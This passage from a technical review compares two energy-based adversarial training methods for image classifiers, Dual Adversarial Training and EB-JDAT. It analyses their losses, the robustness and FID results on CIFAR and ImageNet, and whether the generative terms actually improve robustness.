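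Adding the energy of attacked images raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.7 points. Repeated runs of the full method vary by about 0.2 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But the run without energy terms collapsed at epoch 41 of 100, so some of the gain may come from longer training. Adding the generative term, which makes the network a density model, changed robust accuracy by −0.08 points.

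### Dual Adversarial Training

Yin and colleagues take a different approach in Dual Adversarial Training (DAT), the 2026 method that replaces JEM's Langevin sampler with PGD. Its loss has two parts, and PGD supplies images for both. The classification loss is the cross-entropy on attacked training images, as in standard adversarial training. The generative loss turns density estimation into a yes-or-no question about whether an image is real:

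−log σ(−E(x)) − log( 1 − σ(−E(x̂)) ), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)).

Here x is a real image and x̂ is a contrastive image, which the network should recognise as not real. DAT makes contrastive images as follows:

1. Take an image from outside the training classes and choose a class y′ at random.
2. Take up to T steps of fixed length down the gradient of the joint energy E(x,y′), with no added noise and no limit on the total change.
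3. Use the result as x̂ in the generative loss.

JEM's loss gives every real image the same weight when lowering its energy, however low that energy already is. DAT weights each real image by 1 − σ(−E(x)), which is 0.5 at an energy of 0 but only 0.007 at −5. The weight on contrastive images likewise shrinks as their energy rises. This keeps the energies from diverging, which is one way JEM's training fails.

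Training has two stages because batch normalisation disrupts the generative loss. The first stage is ordinary adversarial training with batch normalisation on, and anyone who already has a robust classifier can skip it. The second stage freezes the normalisation statistics and trains with both losses. On CIFAR-10, the first stage lasts 300 epochs, and the second lasts 26 and adds about 41% to the computation. None of the five repeated runs on each dataset diverged.

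Adversarial training also helps the generative part. In one experiment on ImageNet, Yin and colleagues used ordinary cross-entropy in the second stage, and the gradient of the correct logit with respect to the image grew by orders of magnitude, whereas it stayed bounded with adversarial training. According to them, adversarial training limits the largest factor by which a small change to the image can change the logits, and the gradient of any single logit cannot exceed that factor. This is why DAT does not need the gradient penalty that the 2022 method used.

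### What the generative loss does to robustness

The next table shows accuracy under AutoAttack with ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5 on the two CIFAR datasets and up to 3.0 on ImageNet, where the network is a ResNet-50. DAT starts from the adversarially trained networks in the table.

| Data | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 92.43 | 75.73 | 28.41 |
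| CIFAR-10 | RATIO | 92.23 | 76.25 | 21.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | DAT, T = 40 | 91.92 | 75.75 | 9.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | DAT, T = 50 | 90.72 | 74.65 | 7.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 72.16 | 47.78 | 23.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | RATIO | 71.58 | 47.74 | 24.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | DAT, T = 45 | 65.76 | 45.94 | 10.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | DAT, T = 50 | 60.12 | 42.55 | 9.53 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 64.91 | 39.96 | 15.12 |
| ImageNet | DAT, T = 15 | 61.31 | 39.96 | 6.87 |
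| ImageNet | DAT, T = 30 | 55.96 | 37.14 | 5.28 |

DAT generates much better images than standard adversarial training does, but it is no more robust. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy under attack differs by 0.02 points. On CIFAR-100, DAT's accuracy is 1.8 points lower under attack and 6.4 points lower on clean images. DAT also used 80 Million Tiny Images, which standard adversarial training did not.

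Using more steps to produce the contrastive images improves FID in every case but lowers both clean and robust accuracy. Shifting weight from the classification loss to the generative loss has a similar effect. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 75.97% with more weight on classification, 75.73% with equal weights and 75.11% with more weight on generation. Yin and colleagues suggest that the generative loss shifts the network's internal features towards those that describe the data well and somewhat weakens those that make it robust.

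This comparison is better controlled than most, but not perfectly. DAT's second stage gives the classifier 26 more epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which could offset a small loss from the generative term. The team also chose the first-stage network for its robust accuracy and the final one for its FID, which could hide a small gain. One variant, which used the same strong image augmentation for both losses, scored 75.93%, 0.2 points above adversarial training. Neither the extra epochs nor the choice of checkpoint could plausibly hide a large benefit.

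DAT does not help against random corruptions either. Across 15 kinds of blur, noise, weather and other damage to CIFAR-10 images, its average error rate was 19.84%, compared with 19.63% for adversarial training.

### The jump on ImageNet

One large gain in robustness on ImageNet may partly reflect a difference in the attacks used for training. With ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 radius of 3.0 is 33.38% for adversarial training and 56.40% for DAT. The adversarially trained network was trained against ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255, while the DAT classifier's own adversarial training switched to ℓ2 attacks in the second stage. The appendix gives results for a DAT network that kept the ℓ∞ attacks throughout.

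| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 3.0 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 78.25 | 59.40 | 33.38 | 44.46 |
| DAT, ℓ∞ | 76.58 | 57.94 | 33.40 | 4.11 |
| DAT, ℓ2 | 75.73 | 51.90 | 56.40 | 3.29 |

When trained with the same norm, DAT is 1.5 points less robust to ℓ∞ attacks and equally robust to ℓ2 attacks, so almost all of the rise from 33.38% to 56.40% comes from training against the attack used in the test. The fair comparison for the 56.40% would be the same network after a second stage of ℓ2 adversarial training without the generative loss.

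### An energy that is flat on the data

DAT's generative loss does not estimate how probable an image is, even in theory. Yin and colleagues analysed an ideal case with unlimited data, a network that can represent any function and a search that always finds the lowest energy. If some real images had lower energy than others, the search would move every contrastive image to them, and training would raise their energy again. This stops only when the energy is equal across all images that can occur in the data (the support of the distribution).

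At that point the network cannot distinguish real images from contrastive ones, so it outputs 0.5. Since σ(−E(x)) = 0.5 only at E(x) = 0, the marginal energy is zero for every image in the support. The exponentials of the logits then sum to one, and the cross-entropy makes each logit equal to the log-probability of its class, log p(y | x). Outside the support, the marginal energy is zero or higher.

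If one kind of photograph is 100 times as common as another, a true density model would give it an energy lower by log 100, or about 4.6. DAT's ideal energy is the same for both, a limit that Yin and colleagues acknowledge. Such an energy could at best separate plausible images from implausible ones. It would give a purifier no gradient to follow once an image was plausible, and an energy limit on perturbations would permit every plausible image equally, including convincing pictures of another class.

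The ideal solution doesn't require a robust classifier either. Any classifier can be combined with any marginal energy, so an ordinary one could meet all the conditions by assigning zero energy to every image, including images of static. Any robustness therefore has to come from the classification loss.

In practice the search takes only a few dozen steps, so contrastive images remain recognisable and the energy function still learns something. Yin and colleagues compared random pairs of one CIFAR-10 image and one image of pure noise, and the CIFAR-10 image had the lower energy in 99.95% of them. When they used photographs of house numbers instead of noise, the figure was only 80.11%, compared with 96.09% for the classifier's ordinary confidence. They also note that DAT generates varied images, and suggest that a short search acts like a sampler. But the variety could come from the different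 starting images, so it isn't good evidence that the energy ranks plausible images correctly.

### Why the two methods seem to disagree

Jiang and colleagues credit their energy terms with making EB-JDAT more robust than the best adversarial training, while DAT's generative loss does not improve robustness. The findings differ partly because the papers use different baselines. EB-JDAT has a large lead over methods from other papers, but the results it lists for them are fairly low. For example, it lists 51.90% for adversarial weight perturbation, which scores 56.17% on RobustBench with a somewhat larger network. Yin and colleagues compare DAT with the network it started from. A similar comparison within EB-JDAT reduces its gain to 1.7 points.

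The generative term had little effect on robust accuracy in either method, lowering it by 0.08 points in EB-JDAT and raising it by 0.02 points in DAT on CIFAR-10. DAT lost accuracy when this term had more influence.

The remaining 1.7 points come from a term in EB-JDAT that trains the network to give an attacked image nearly the same energy as the original. DAT has no such term and never applies its generative loss to attacked training images. A penalty on how far an attack can move the energy also limits, at least on average, how far the attack can move the logits, so a small gain is plausible. DER works similarly and gained 2.3 points over standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 without generating any images. The benefit would then come from smoothing the network's output around each training image rather than from learning which images are probable.

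DAT and EB-JDAT also differ in which part of the training stabilises the other. In DAT, adversarial training keeps the energy term from diverging, whereas in EB-JDAT the energy of attacked images kept the adversarially trained classifier from collapsing. Standard adversarial training rarely collapses, so the collapse without it probably came from something specific to EB-JDAT's setup, such as its five-step search or its optimiser settings. Completing all 100 epochs without the energy terms would show how much of the 1.7 points remains.
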